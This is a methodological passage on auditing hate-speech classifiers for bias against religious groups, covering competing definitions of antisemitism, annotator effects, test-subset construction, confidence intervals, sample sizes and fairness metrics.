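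The post "Israel was a racist project from the start" closely matches one of the IHRA's examples, but under the Declaration it is not antisemitic on its face. If a classifier flags it, an auditor using the IHRA text would probably record a true positive and one using the Declaration a false positive. Neither result is certain, because both texts tell readers to consider the context. For the Declaration this can include the speaker's identity, which annotators rarely know. The Declaration is also not meant to form part of a "hate speech code". An auditor can still use it to measure errors, but a platform that used it to justify removing posts would be going against that intention.

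Both texts differ from the scheme of Ramponi and colleagues on doctrine. They define antisemitism by hostility to Jews, and neither lists contempt for Judaism's beliefs as an example. An auditor who compared religions using the IHRA definition for Jews, the UK definition for Muslims and the broad definition for Christians would count some attacks on a state in the first case, require proof of intent in the second and include attacks on doctrine in the third. Any difference in error rates could then come from the definitions alone. Using a single scheme for all religions avoids most of this problem, even if it fits each religion less well.

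Researchers can also avoid the dispute by leaving out the disputed material. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification*, Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2026) kept only the types of incident that both the IHRA text and the Declaration count as antisemitic. They dropped reports whose only labels concerned hostility to Israel. Their results therefore do not depend on which side is right, but they cannot be used to judge how a model handles posts about Israel, which may be what a platform's moderators most need to know.

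### Muslim and Arab, Jewish and Israeli

Many posts attack people for their religion and their ethnicity at once, or confuse the two. Ramponi and colleagues class hatred of Arabs as racism and hatred of Muslims as religious hate. Their Italian annotators could apply both labels to a tweet. They labelled 58 tweets racist, and labelled 44 of those religious hate as well. The English annotators had to choose one label. If the Italian annotators had done the same, the count for racism could have dropped from 58 to 14, or the count for religious hate from 557 to about 510, depending on which label they preferred.

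Merging the groups also changes the numbers. In the corpus that Shah and colleagues used, 779 training texts targeted Muslims and 262 targeted Arabs. Counting Arabs as Muslims would raise the Muslim total by up to a third, even though many Arabs are Christians and most Muslims are not Arabs. The UK definition instead goes by the attacker's perception, so abuse of a Sikh whom the attacker takes for a Muslim is anti-Muslim hostility. An annotator who can give only one label must decide whether to count such a post as targeting Muslims or Sikhs. A few dozen of these posts could make up a large part of the Sikh count but would hardly change the Muslim count.

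Separating race from religion makes little sense for Jews. Halevy and colleagues note that Jewish identity includes faith, ancestry, ethnicity and peoplehood. Ramponi and colleagues classify hatred of Israelis for their nationality as racism, and put attacks on Israel as a country under "others". "Sionisti" (Zionists) was among the 15 Italian words most indicative of abuse but not among those most indicative of religious hate, which suggests that annotators often put attacks on Zionists in another category.

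Jikeli and colleagues used the IHRA definition and sampled tweets containing "Israel" separately from those containing "Jew" or words beginning with it. Their annotators judged 31 and 23 of the 247 "Israel" tweets to be certainly or probably antisemitic, compared with 31 and 21 of the 172 "Jew" tweets. An audit that treated Israel as a purely political subject would miss much of what this definition counts as antisemitic.

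### Whether the annotator's religion matters

People may notice hatred of their own group more readily. In the largest test of this, *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 136,000 labels from some 8,000 crowd workers who had stated their religion, age, politics and other characteristics. For each characteristic, the researchers compared the labels of people who had it with the labels that everyone else gave the same posts.

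Religious annotators generally labelled more posts hateful than others did, and atheists labelled fewer. Young adults and people with doctorates also labelled fewer posts hateful. Because the comparison looked at one characteristic at a time, age or education could explain part of the difference.

There is weaker evidence that people judge hatred of their own group differently from others. Across religion, race, gender, age and sexuality, annotators differed significantly from others in 16 of 29 comparisons about hatred of their own group. They were stricter in ten and more lenient in six. The researchers measured how often the two groups disagreed (prevalence) and how one-sided the disagreements were (intensity, from −1 to +1). Intensity was mostly within 0.25 of zero. If two groups disagree on 20% of posts with an intensity of 0.25, one is stricter on 12.5% and more lenient on 7.5%, a net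 difference of five percentage points. Mormon annotators were one of the exceptions, and differed considerably from everyone else on posts about Mormons.

So an annotator's religion does affect labels, but usually less than the choices of definition described above. It could still distort a comparison between religions if all the annotators share one background. The three Italian annotators of Ramponi and colleagues were all atheists or non-practising Christians from Catholic backgrounds, because the team had trouble finding Jewish or Muslim experts who were native speakers. For the English data they did not ask about religion at all, citing the EU's data protection law. (That law does allow exceptions, for example with explicit consent.)

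### Language models as stand-ins

Some researchers have tried to fill such gaps by telling a language model to answer as a member of the group. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, gave models 210 texts about Muslims and 186 about Jews from ToxiGen, the corpus of mostly implicit hatred. The simplest prompt told the model that it was, say, a Muslim and a data annotator. For both groups, the outsider persona was a Catholic. These are the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash:

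| Persona | Hatred of Muslims missed | Harmless texts about Muslims flagged | Hatred of Jews missed | Harmless texts about Jews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 5.1% | 49.5% | 17.4% |
| Member of the group | 58.6% | 5.1% | 60.2% | 8.6% |
| Catholic | 61.3% | 4.0% | 60.2% | 9.7% |

The paper reports that personas from the target group were more accurate than outsiders, but the evidence for Muslims and Jews is very thin. The published rates are consistent with a sample of 111 hateful and 99 harmless texts about Muslims, so the Muslim and Catholic personas differ by three missed texts and one false alarm. Both personas missed more hateful texts than the model did without a persona. The paper says that results without a persona typically fell between those for target-group and outsider personas, but for both Muslims and Jews, the model did better on the paper's main accuracy score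 without a persona than with either type.

A more elaborate method, which used Wikipedia to build a detailed character, produced a larger gap with Gemini. The Muslim persona missed 59.5% of the hatred of Muslims and the Catholic one missed 70.2%. With GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 60.6% and 63.3%. However, the characters also had traits other than religion. One Catholic was a woman from a small rural town who wanted stricter border controls, so her politics may have mattered as much as her faith.

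Gajewska and colleagues scored the personas against labels from ToxiGen's crowd workers, not from Muslims or Jews. A Muslim persona could therefore lose points for judging as most Muslims would, if the crowd workers disagreed.

Giorgi and colleagues made the more direct comparison by giving a small open model, Solar, each human annotator's stated characteristics and having it relabel the same posts. Human labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations of annotator and target characteristics, while the model's labels differed significantly in only 65. Where both showed a bias, the direction and strength of the model's bias were essentially unrelated to those of the humans' bias (a correlation of −0.1). All these models are old or small by current standards. Newer ones may imitate people better, but until someone shows that they do, a persona is no substitute for annotators from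 the group.

### What to record

An auditor should publish the definition together with rulings on borderline cases, including posts about doctrine, institutions or states, cases of mistaken identity, and posts with two targets. A short definition is not enough, as Jikeli and colleagues had to write out which "classic stereotypes" the IHRA text refers to before their annotators could apply it. The auditor should also state whether annotators saw the thread and images or only the text, how they were trained, and their religious backgrounds if they agreed to share them.

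Annotator agreement should be reported separately for each religion, because inconsistent labels can look like classifier bias. For example, a perfect classifier might be tested on 1,000 posts about one religion, of which 100 are hateful. If annotators mislabel 10% of the hateful posts and 2% of the harmless ones, 108 posts would be labelled hateful. The classifier would appear to miss the 18 of these that are actually harmless, or 17%. For a second religion with the same mix of posts but half as many annotation mistakes, it would appear to miss 9%. The classifier would therefore seem almost twice as likely to miss hatred of the first group.

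Finally, the auditor should report what happened to disputed posts. Vidgen and Yasseri went with the majority. Ramponi and colleagues had a third expert settle the Italian disputes but dropped English tweets without a clear majority. Dropping hard cases tends to make a classifier look better, especially for a religion with many disputed posts. Jikeli and colleagues kept more information by using a five-point scale and letting annotators record that they disagreed with the definition. One annotator of the "Jew" tweets was confident that 10 were antisemitic and thought another 21 probably were, while the other annotator's counts were 9 and 12. With records like these, an auditor can calculate the error rates twice, counting the doubtful posts first as hateful and then as harmless, and check whether the gap between religions appears both times.

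## Building a test subset for one religious group

To find out whether a classifier makes more mistakes about Muslims than about other people, an auditor needs a target-specific subset of texts about Muslims and a comparison set. The comparison set can be the background set (the texts in the same corpus that do not mention Muslims) or a matching subset for another religion. Both sets must include hateful texts, to measure under-flagging, and harmless texts, to measure over-flagging. Few corpora come sorted this way, so the auditor has to choose a rule for selecting texts. A poor rule can create a difference in error rates between two religions that the classifier did not cause, or hide a real one.

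### Four selection rules

An auditor can select texts using target labels, in which annotators recorded whom each text attacks, or mention labels, in which they recorded which groups it refers to. The auditor can also search for words such as "Muslim" and "Islam", or have a second model predict the target. Each method misses certain kinds of text.

| Rule | Texts it tends to lose | Likely effect on the error rates |
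|---|---|---|
| Target labels | Harmless texts, if annotators named targets only for hateful ones; coded attacks that annotators did not recognise | No false positive rate; false negative rate too low |
| Mention labels | Mentions that annotators overlooked or disagreed about | False negative rate somewhat too low; overlooked mentions end up in the background set |
| Keywords | Texts that use slurs, code words, misspellings or "they" instead of the name | False negative rate too low; false positive rate wrong in either direction |
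| Predicted target | Indirect attacks; texts about small groups | False negative rate too low; wrongly included texts pull both rates towards those of other groups |

The measured false negative rate tends to be too low because a text that is hard to recognise as being about a group is often hard to recognise as hateful too. Suppose 100 hateful posts attack Jews, 60 by name and 40 through code words. A classifier misses 6 of the 60 and 24 of the 40, so its false negative rate is 30%. A search for "Jew" and "Jewish" finds only the 60 that name them and gives a rate of 10%. A target-prediction model that recognises all 60 of these and half of the other 40 gives about 22.5% (18 of 80). If attacks on another religion nearly always name it, the keyword search will leave out many more misses for Jews than for that religion.

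Selecting posts by keyword can raise or lower the measured false positive rate. A search for "Muslim" misses harmless posts such as "We break our fast at sunset". A classifier that reacts to the word "Muslim" would seldom flag these, so leaving them out makes the measured rate higher than the rate for all harmless posts about Muslims. A search for "Christian" also returns posts about people named Christian. The classifier will wrongly flag few of these, so including them lowers the measured rate for Christians and widens the apparent gap with Muslims.

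Human labels avoid most false matches, but annotators miss some mentions of a group. *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs* (Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, 2022) examined this problem in Civil Comments. The researchers assigned a comment to a group if at least half of the comment's annotators had marked it as mentioning that group. One comment containing the word "gay" did not qualify, because only four of its ten annotators had marked it as mentioning gay people. The researchers then searched 18,948 comments with no gender or sexual orientation label for terms from a specialist vocabulary, and found 575 (3%) that annotators had apparently missed. Some of these matches look doubtful. The program took "hon" in "Most liberals are white hon" for a transphobic slur, though the writer probably meant "honey". Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for religion.

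Even a low rate of overlooked mentions matters when the background set is large. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) used a test set of 20,000 Civil Comments, of which 247 counted as mentioning Muslims and 18,217 as background. If annotators had missed a mention of Muslims in 1% of the background comments, they would have missed 182 comments, almost three quarters as many as they found.

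### Subsets without harmless texts

The most serious problem arises when annotators record a target only for hateful texts. This is a natural way to design a corpus, since a harmless text attacks nobody. It leads an auditor into trouble step by step, as these invented numbers show:

1. A corpus has 10,000 posts. Annotators judge 5,000 of them hateful and name the target of each. Of these, 600 attack Muslims.
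2. The auditor selects every post with the target "Muslims". All 600 are hateful.
3. The classifier misses 120 of them, a false negative rate of 20%.
4. With no harmless posts, the false positive rate is zero divided by zero. Precision is 100% however bad the classifier is, and accuracy is simply the share of hateful posts caught.
5. To fill the hole, the auditor searches the 5,000 harmless posts for "Muslim" and "Islam" and finds 250. The classifier flags 50 of these, a false positive rate of 20%.

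The classifier's two error rates now appear equal, but the auditor selected the hateful and harmless posts by different rules. The hateful posts are in the subset because of whom they attack, whatever words they use, while the harmless ones are there because they contain "Muslim" or "Islam". Suppose 400 of the 600 hateful posts also contain one of those words, and the classifier misses 40 of these (10%) and 80 of the other 200 (40%). Among posts that contain either word, it therefore flags 20% of the harmless ones and misses only 10% of the hateful ones. The mixed rule has hidden the fact that these words make the classifier more likely to flag a post.

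The simplest fix is to apply the same keyword search to both halves and report the 200 remaining hateful posts separately. A better one is to have annotators read a random sample of the harmless posts and mark every mention of Muslims, including those that use none of the keywords. This is slow because most harmless posts don't mention religion.

Whether an auditor faces this problem depends on the corpus. These are the rules in three that researchers often use:

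| Corpus | What annotators recorded | Does this cover harmless texts? |
|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | The groups each post targets | In principle, but most normal posts have no target |
| Civil Comments | The identities each comment mentions, with seven labels for religion | Yes, for the roughly 448,000 comments that have identity labels |
| Measuring Hate Speech | The groups each comment is "directed at or about" | Yes, including supportive comments |

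Two papers describe the target labels in HateXplain differently. *Fairness-Aware Multi-Group Target Detection in Online Discussion* (Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease, 2026) states that annotators recorded targets for both toxic and non-toxic posts. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation—Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) drops the annotations that named no target and reports that these came mainly from normal posts. The papers can both be right if annotators were free to name a group in a normal post but usually did not. The few normal posts with a target would then be unrepresentative, perhaps because they came closest to being attacks, and a false positive rate measured on them would be too high.

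Talukdar and colleagues then kept only annotations in which someone had marked the words that justified the label. Annotators do this for hateful and offensive posts, so the final collection should contain almost no normal ones. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing classifiers' explanations with human ones. Anyone reusing the collection to measure over-flagging, which requires normal posts, would have to return to step 4.

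Only about a quarter of the 1.8 million comments in Civil Comments have identity labels. If a researcher samples from the whole corpus and treats a missing label as "no identity mentioned", the background set will include unlabelled comments about Muslims, Jews and other groups. This may have happened in Surana's study, which sampled from the full corpus and had 91% of its test comments in the background set.

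The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, with about 50,000 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, comes closest to what an auditor needs. Despite the name, its "target" question covers comments that support or praise a group as well as those that attack it. Annotators who chose religion then picked specific religions, so an auditor can use one rule to select both hateful and harmless comments about a religious group.

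### Letting a model find the target

In *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora*, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained a target-prediction model on that corpus. The model estimates whether a comment concerns any of eight kinds of identity, including religion, race and gender. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1, was between 0.7 and 0.85 for religion, race, gender and sexual orientation. Precision was generally higher than recall, so the model missed relevant comments more often than it included irrelevant ones.

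F1 for religion varied across other corpora. It was 0.94 on HateCheck, a set of short artificial sentences that mostly name their target plainly and in which the only religious group is Muslims. It was 0.77 on posts from the social network Gab. Annotators had recorded targets only for the hateful Gab posts, so Sachdeva and colleagues had to cut the corpus from 27,665 posts to the 7,801 that had a target. An auditor who wants the model to find harmless mentions of religion therefore cannot rely on the Gab result.

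The model also predicts only "religion" as a whole. The researchers built finer versions for race and gender, and these did worse on groups with few examples. A version for single religions would probably do worse on Sikhs or Buddhists for the same reason.

The effect of wrongly included texts is easy to calculate if they are otherwise typical of the groups they really concern:

measured rate = s × rate for the group + (1 − s) × rate for the others

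Here s is the share of texts in the subset that really concern the group. If a classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless posts about Muslims and 4% of other harmless posts, and s is 80%, the measured rate for Muslims is 8.8%. The gap shrinks from 6 percentage points to 4.8. Randomly including texts that don't concern the group therefore makes a biased classifier look fairer. The effect of missed texts is harder to predict because it depends on which ones the model misses. *De-Biasing the Bias*, a 2024 paper on fairness assessments in general, derives the error for any metric of this type when group membership is only estimated, and gives a way to calculate a plausible range for the true gap.

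For rare groups, s can be very low even if the target model seems decent. Gupta and colleagues give an invented example of 200 posts, of which 100 target group A and 20 target group B. For each group, the model finds 80% of the posts that target it and wrongly adds 30% of the rest. The subset for A then has 80 correct posts and 30 wrong ones, while the subset for B has 16 correct posts and 54 wrong ones, so more than three quarters of the posts in B's subset do not target B. These error rates are deliberately high, but with any target model, the subset for Sikhs will be less pure than the subset for Muslims if the model wrongly adds posts at the same rate for both groups.

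Gupta and colleagues tried to reduce such differences by training a target model with a penalty for unequal errors between groups. With ordinary training on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, balanced accuracy ranged from 65% for Native Americans to 87% for Black people. The penalty narrowed the range to between 78% and 84%, cutting the gap from 21.9 points to 5.5. On HateXplain, the gap fell from 11.0 points to 5.2. They tested only racial and ethnic groups, so the benefit for religions is unknown. Even with equal accuracy, the subsets for different groups can contain different shares of wrong posts. In their invented example, a model with the same accuracy for both groups puts 41 wrong posts and 15 correct ones in the subset for group B.

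A target model is therefore more useful for suggesting texts for the subset than for making the final selection. Annotators can check the texts it suggests, and also check a random sample of those it rejected to estimate what the subset is missing.

### Texts about several groups

Many texts mention more than one religion, often to compare them. Surana assigned each comment to the first identity it mentioned, so "Christians and Muslims both fast" belongs only to the Christian subset. Suppose 200 harmless comments mention Muslims and 50 of them mention Christians first. If a classifier flags 10 of those 50 and 12 of the other 150, its false positive rate for all comments about Muslims is 11%. Under the first-mention rule, the rate is 8%, because the 50 comments with the higher error rate move to the Christian subset.

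Surana seems not to have applied the rule throughout. The published group sizes add up to 2,427, but only 1,783 of the test comments are outside the background set, so some comments must count towards more than one group. Perhaps the rule affected only the weights used in training.

Talukdar and colleagues instead copied each post into the subset of every group it targets. No group loses posts this way, but the same mistake can count against two religions, which makes their error rates more alike than they would be on separate posts. An auditor can report error rates both for all texts that mention Muslims and for those that mention no other group. If the gap with Christians appears only in the first, texts that compare religions may be the cause.

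Repeating a post for each annotator also makes a corpus look larger than it is. HateXplain has 20,148 posts, each with about three annotators. Talukdar and colleagues list 3,214 entries for Islam, but each entry is one annotator's judgement of one post, so the entries may cover little more than 1,000 different posts. Gupta and colleagues report 57,687 posts for HateXplain and 135,556 for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, so they too were probably counting annotations. If copies of one post ended up in both the training and the test data, their accuracy figures are too high.

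The labels don't record whether two identities belong to the same person. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that a comment about a Black woman gets the same two labels as a comment about a Black person and a woman. Likewise, an auditor cannot tell from the labels whether a post abuses Muslim women or insults Muslims in one sentence and women in the next.

### Balance and sentence patterns

Auditors sometimes balance a subset so that half of it is hateful. This makes sense for precision, accuracy and F1, which all change with the share of hateful sentences. It is unnecessary for the false positive rate, which uses only the harmless sentences, and the false negative rate, which uses only the hateful ones. Of the HateXplain sentences with Muslim terms described earlier, only about 124 were harmless, so balancing by deletion would discard some 3,900 hateful sentences without making the false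 positive rate more precise. The auditor can keep them all and give the harmless sentences more weight when a metric needs balance.

The alternative is to bring in harmless texts from elsewhere, but the two halves may differ in length, topic or source. A classifier could score well by using those differences, or badly because the new texts are unlike its training data.

Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*. They used an earlier dataset, built by searching Twitter only for sentences in which a group's name was the subject of a negative verb, as in "Muslims bungle everything". The search covered Jews, Muslims, women, gay people and lesbians, using their ordinary names and no slurs. They trained three simple classifiers on these tweets, then tested them on tweets of the same kind and on a more varied collection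 of indirect hatred. The table shows the F1 scores as percentages.

| Test data | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence pattern | 74 | 71 | 74 |
| Varied sentences | 53 | 51 | 59 |
| Varied sentences, with different negatives | 52 | 44 | 60 |
| Varied sentences, only hatred of the original groups | 58 | 52 | 65 |
| Varied sentences, after training on some of them | 65 | 71 | 71 |

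The drop of 15 to 20 points between the first two rows could have had several causes. The negatives in the varied collection (the texts that do not count as hatred of a group) were mostly other kinds of abuse, which are easy to confuse with such hatred. But when Parent and colleagues replaced them with non-abusive posts, two of the three classifiers did even worse. New target groups explain part of the drop, as the fourth row shows, but not most of it. Parent and colleagues conclude that the single sentence pattern was the cause. That is plausible, but different teams had annotated the two collections under different guidelines, which could also have contributed. Training on some of the varied tweets would help with that problem too.

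The paper has no separate scores for Muslims or Jews, and its classifiers are far simpler than current ones. Its lesson for auditors is that a subset built from "Muslims" plus a negative verb tests how a classifier handles blunt generalisations that name the group, but leaves out questions, jokes, replies and insults addressed to one person. The subset's harmless posts are also unusual, since most harmless posts about Muslims do not pair the name with a negative verb.

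Parent and colleagues avoided large language models because the test tweets might have been in their training data. Any auditor who tests prompted classifiers on a subset of a public corpus faces the same risk. A model that has memorized the published labels will seem to produce fewer false positives and false negatives.

### Academic corpora and a day on Twitter

Even a well-chosen subset reflects the mix of hatred in its corpus. With HateDay, the collection of random tweets from one day in 2022, researchers can compare that mix with the one on a real platform. Tonneau and colleagues had annotators name the target of each hateful tweet in their own words. They then compared these targets with those in existing datasets, taking most of the figures for those datasets from the review by Yu and colleagues.

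Hatred of political groups was much more common on Twitter than in the datasets in two thirds of the twelve languages and countries, and made up as much as 66% of all hatred in the German sample. Hatred based on gender was also often more common on Twitter than in the datasets, while religious hatred was less common. The pattern varied a lot by place. For example, religious hatred was common in the Indian sample but absent from the Kenyan one.

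This matters more for the background set than for the religious subset. In ten of the twelve samples, political hatred made up a larger share of the hateful tweets the best classifier missed than of all hateful tweets, and religious hatred made up a smaller share in ten. A hateful tweet counted as missed if its score was not in the top 1%. A classifier may therefore look better at detecting hatred of Muslims than other hatred on Twitter, where much of the other hatred is political. The same classifier could look worse on an academic corpus, where the background consists mainly of openly racist or sexist posts. Comparing two religions directly avoids this problem, as does reporting which kinds of hatred the background set contains and whether the definition of hate speech covers political groups.

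HateDay cannot replace a purpose-built subset. Its annotators named targets only for hateful tweets, so its labels don't identify non-hateful tweets about a religious group. It also contains little hatred of any kind. The Kenyan sample has 31 hateful tweets. The Indian sample has the most, but no more than 430, of which fewer than 180 attack a religion. A practical compromise is to measure error rates on a larger subset from an academic corpus and use HateDay to check whether the forms of hatred in that subset are realistic.

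### How many texts are enough

Of the 20,000 comments in Surana's test set, only 247 mention Muslims and 83 mention Jews. The results omit Hindus and atheists because each group had fewer than 50 comments, the study's minimum. Only toxic comments can be used to measure under-flagging. If the shares that Vaidya and colleagues found in Civil Comments apply, about 37 of the comments about Muslims and 9 of those about Jews are toxic. Surana left out one of the two standard scores for under-flagging for both groups because each had fewer than 50 toxic comments.

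A confidence interval expresses how much a rate could be off because of the luck of the sample. For a rate p measured on n texts, the Wilson interval, a standard choice for small samples, runs between these two values:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With z = 1.96, about 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. Here is what the formula gives if a classifier misses 30% of the hateful texts:

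| Hateful texts | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
| 40 | 12 | 18% to 45% |
| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 400 | 120 | 26% to 35% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% |

If a classifier misses 30% of 40 hateful texts, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from just under 20% to almost 50%. Quadrupling the number of texts only roughly halves the width of that range.

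For metrics without a simple formula for the confidence interval, such as AUC, auditors usually use the bootstrap. A program draws 40 texts at random from the 40 in the subset, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the metric on this new set, repeats this many times (1,000 in Surana's study) and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the corpus has several annotations per post, the program should draw whole posts, or it will treat three opinions about one post as three independent tests. The bootstrap is also unreliable when errors are very rare. If a classifier misses none of 9 hateful posts, it misses none in any redrawn set, so the bootstrap interval for the miss rate is 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval is 0% to 30%.

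An auditor can also calculate in advance how many texts a comparison needs. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts about Christians and 10% of those about Muslims. The usual formula for the number of harmless posts per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a gap that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it does exist. At the rates in Surana's test set, finding 430 comments that mention Muslims would require searching about 35,000 comments, and finding 430 that mention Jews would require searching more than 100,000. Detecting a smaller gap, 5% versus 7%, would take about 2,200 harmless posts per group. Comparing one religion with a very large background set takes fewer posts about that religion, because the background rate is then known almost exactly.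 Roughly 200 to 300 harmless posts about the religion are enough to detect a gap of 5% versus 10%, depending on the test. Surana's test set has just about enough comments about Muslims for that, but too few about Jews.

In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) calculates that a researcher needs far more examples, 11,903 in total, to say with 95% confidence that a system is biased when it is 5 percentage points more accurate on one kind of sentence than on another. WinoBias, the largest dataset then available for that test, had 3,160, enough only for gaps of 9.75 points or more. The calculation uses a bound that holds for any distribution of errors, and it assumes the greatest possible variance. With the variance that error rates of 5% and 10% produce, the same formula requires about 980 texts in total, not far from the 860 in the calculation above. Ethayarajh's own trial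 also suggests that the method is cautious, since its 95% intervals contained the true value every time. So 430 per group is a reasonable minimum for this gap, and Ethayarajh is still right that many test sets are too small to show bias unless it is severe. They are also too small to rule it out, so "no significant difference" between 83 comments and 247 is weak evidence that a classifier is fair.

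### Comparing many small groups

Testing several religions at once raises the risk of false alarms. With a 5% risk per test, an auditor who compares each of the seven religion labels in Civil Comments with the background set has about a 30% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap even if there are none (1 − 0.95⁷, treating the tests as independent). Testing both error rates raises this to about 51%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With seven comparisons between pairs of groups, the earlier example would then need about 690 harmless posts per group instead of 430. An auditor who chooses the one or two most important comparisons before looking at the results needs fewer posts.

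A related problem affects papers that summarise bias as the gap between the best and worst group. Suppose a classifier misses 30% of hateful texts about each of seven religious groups, and the auditor has 40 such texts per group. The measured rates will vary by chance, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 20 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. With 400 texts per group it would still be about 6 points. When the number of texts differs between groups, those with the fewest usually end up at the extremes, because their measured rates vary most.

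Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) analyse this effect in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. They looked at the summary measures in research papers and software tools, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the average distance from the mean, and found that all of them overstate differences between groups. For the variance of the groups' error rates, they give the exact size of the error:

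expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the example with 40 texts per group, the sampling variance is 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40, or 0.00525, which is a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. An auditor can subtract the sampling variance from the measured variance and see what is left. When Lum and colleagues applied their correction to a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

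The ordinary bootstrap does not solve the problem, because redrawing the texts adds a second round of random variation to the one already in the sample. This makes the redrawn gaps larger still and shifts the interval upwards, so Lum and colleagues subtract the sampling variance twice when they calculate intervals. Surana's figures for calibration, another measure that random variation inflates, seem to have this problem. For Muslims, the estimated gap with the background is 0.061, near the bottom of the bootstrap interval of 0.053 to 0.111.

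Researchers often deal with unstable results by dropping small groups, as Surana did with Hindus and atheists. Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised people, because nobody then checks how the classifier treats them. An auditor can leave such groups out of the summary measure but still publish their counts and intervals. For example, if a classifier flags none of 20 harmless comments about Hindus, the 95% interval for its false positive rate is 0% to 16%. That is too wide to compare with the rate for Christians, but a rate of 30% is very unlikely. Another team can also add its own 20 comments to the count.

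## Choosing and calculating fairness metrics

Once an auditor has test sets for two religions, they can compare the classifier's decisions on each set using several metrics, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. In the invented case below, a classifier processes 1,000 posts that mention Muslims, 300 of them hateful, and 1,000 posts that mention Christians, 100 of them hateful.

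| | Posts about Muslims | Posts about Christians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 240 of 300 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 70 of 700 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0 |
| All posts flagged | 310 of 1,000 (31%) | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 14 points |
| Flags that are correct (precision) | 240 of 310 (77%) | 80 of 170 (47%) | 30 points |
| Correct decisions (accuracy) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 890 of 1,000 (89%) | 2 points |

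The classifier has the same error rates for both groups. It appears harsher on posts about Muslims when we compare how many posts it flags, but harsher on posts about Christians when we compare precision, since more than half of its flags there are wrong. Metrics can also give conflicting results for real classifiers. Elsafoury reports that different metrics gave different fairness scores to the same language models on Civil Comments.

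### Equal error rates

A classifier satisfies equalised odds if its false positive rate and its false negative rate are the same for every group. The auditor calculates two gaps:

false positive gap = FPR(group) − FPR(comparison set)

false negative gap = FNR(group) − FNR(comparison set)

The false positive gap shows whether the classifier is more likely to flag harmless posts about Muslims than harmless posts about Christians. The false negative gap shows whether it is more likely to miss abuse of Muslims than abuse of Christians. Neither rate changes just because one group attracts more hatred, so equalised odds is the best starting point for an audit of moderation. Its main limitation is that a gap does not prove that the group's name caused the errors. Harmless posts about one religion may be harder to classify, perhaps because more of them quote insults.

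Researchers often simplify the two gaps in ways that lose information. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (2023), which studies gender, racial and religious bias in toxicity classifiers, reports absolute differences, so readers can't tell which group the bias is against. When several groups count as marginalised, it averages their rates before comparing them with the dominant group's. For example, a classifier might flag 14% of harmless posts about Muslims, 6% of those about Jews and 10% of those about Christians. The average for Muslims and Jews is 10%, the same as the rate for Christians, so the reported gap is zero.

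Dixon and colleagues instead add up the absolute differences over all the identity terms they tested:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR(term)|

This sum grows with the number of terms, so it is not comparable between papers. It was 74.13 for their original classifier. A single model cannot reach that figure with about 50 terms and no difference larger than 1, so the sum presumably covers all ten versions of the model that they trained. The average difference would then be about 15 percentage points per term. Like the other summaries that Lum and colleagues examined, such a sum tends to exaggerate bias when groups are small.

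Error rates also depend on the threshold. Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates were equal on their general test set. A website that uses a different threshold may have quite different gaps between groups.

### Equal flagging rates

Demographic parity requires the classifier to flag the same share of posts about each group, whatever the posts contain:

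demographic parity gap = share flagged(group) − share flagged(comparison set)

To see why this is a poor goal for hate speech, write the share flagged in terms of the base rate b and the true positive rate TPR (the share of hateful posts caught):

share flagged = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR

If the classifier has the same error rates for both groups, the gap equals the difference in base rates times (TPR − FPR). In the invented case, that is 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 points. The gap can be zero only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier flags harmless and hateful posts at the same rate, which would make it useless. A perfect classifier would flag 30% of the posts about Muslims and 10% of those about Christians, a gap of 20 points, so it would look more biased than the imperfect classifier in the table.

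Forcing the shares to be equal causes many errors. If the classifier may flag only 170 of the posts about Muslims, it must miss at least 130 of the 300 hateful ones. If it must flag 310 of the posts about Christians, at least 210 of those flagged will be harmless.

Researchers still use this metric. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* (2025) compares texts in African-American English with other texts and treats an equal chance of a hate speech label as the absence of bias. That is correct only if hate speech is equally common in both sets. (The study also reports an equality gap, which compares how often the classifier labels texts of a given kind correctly.)

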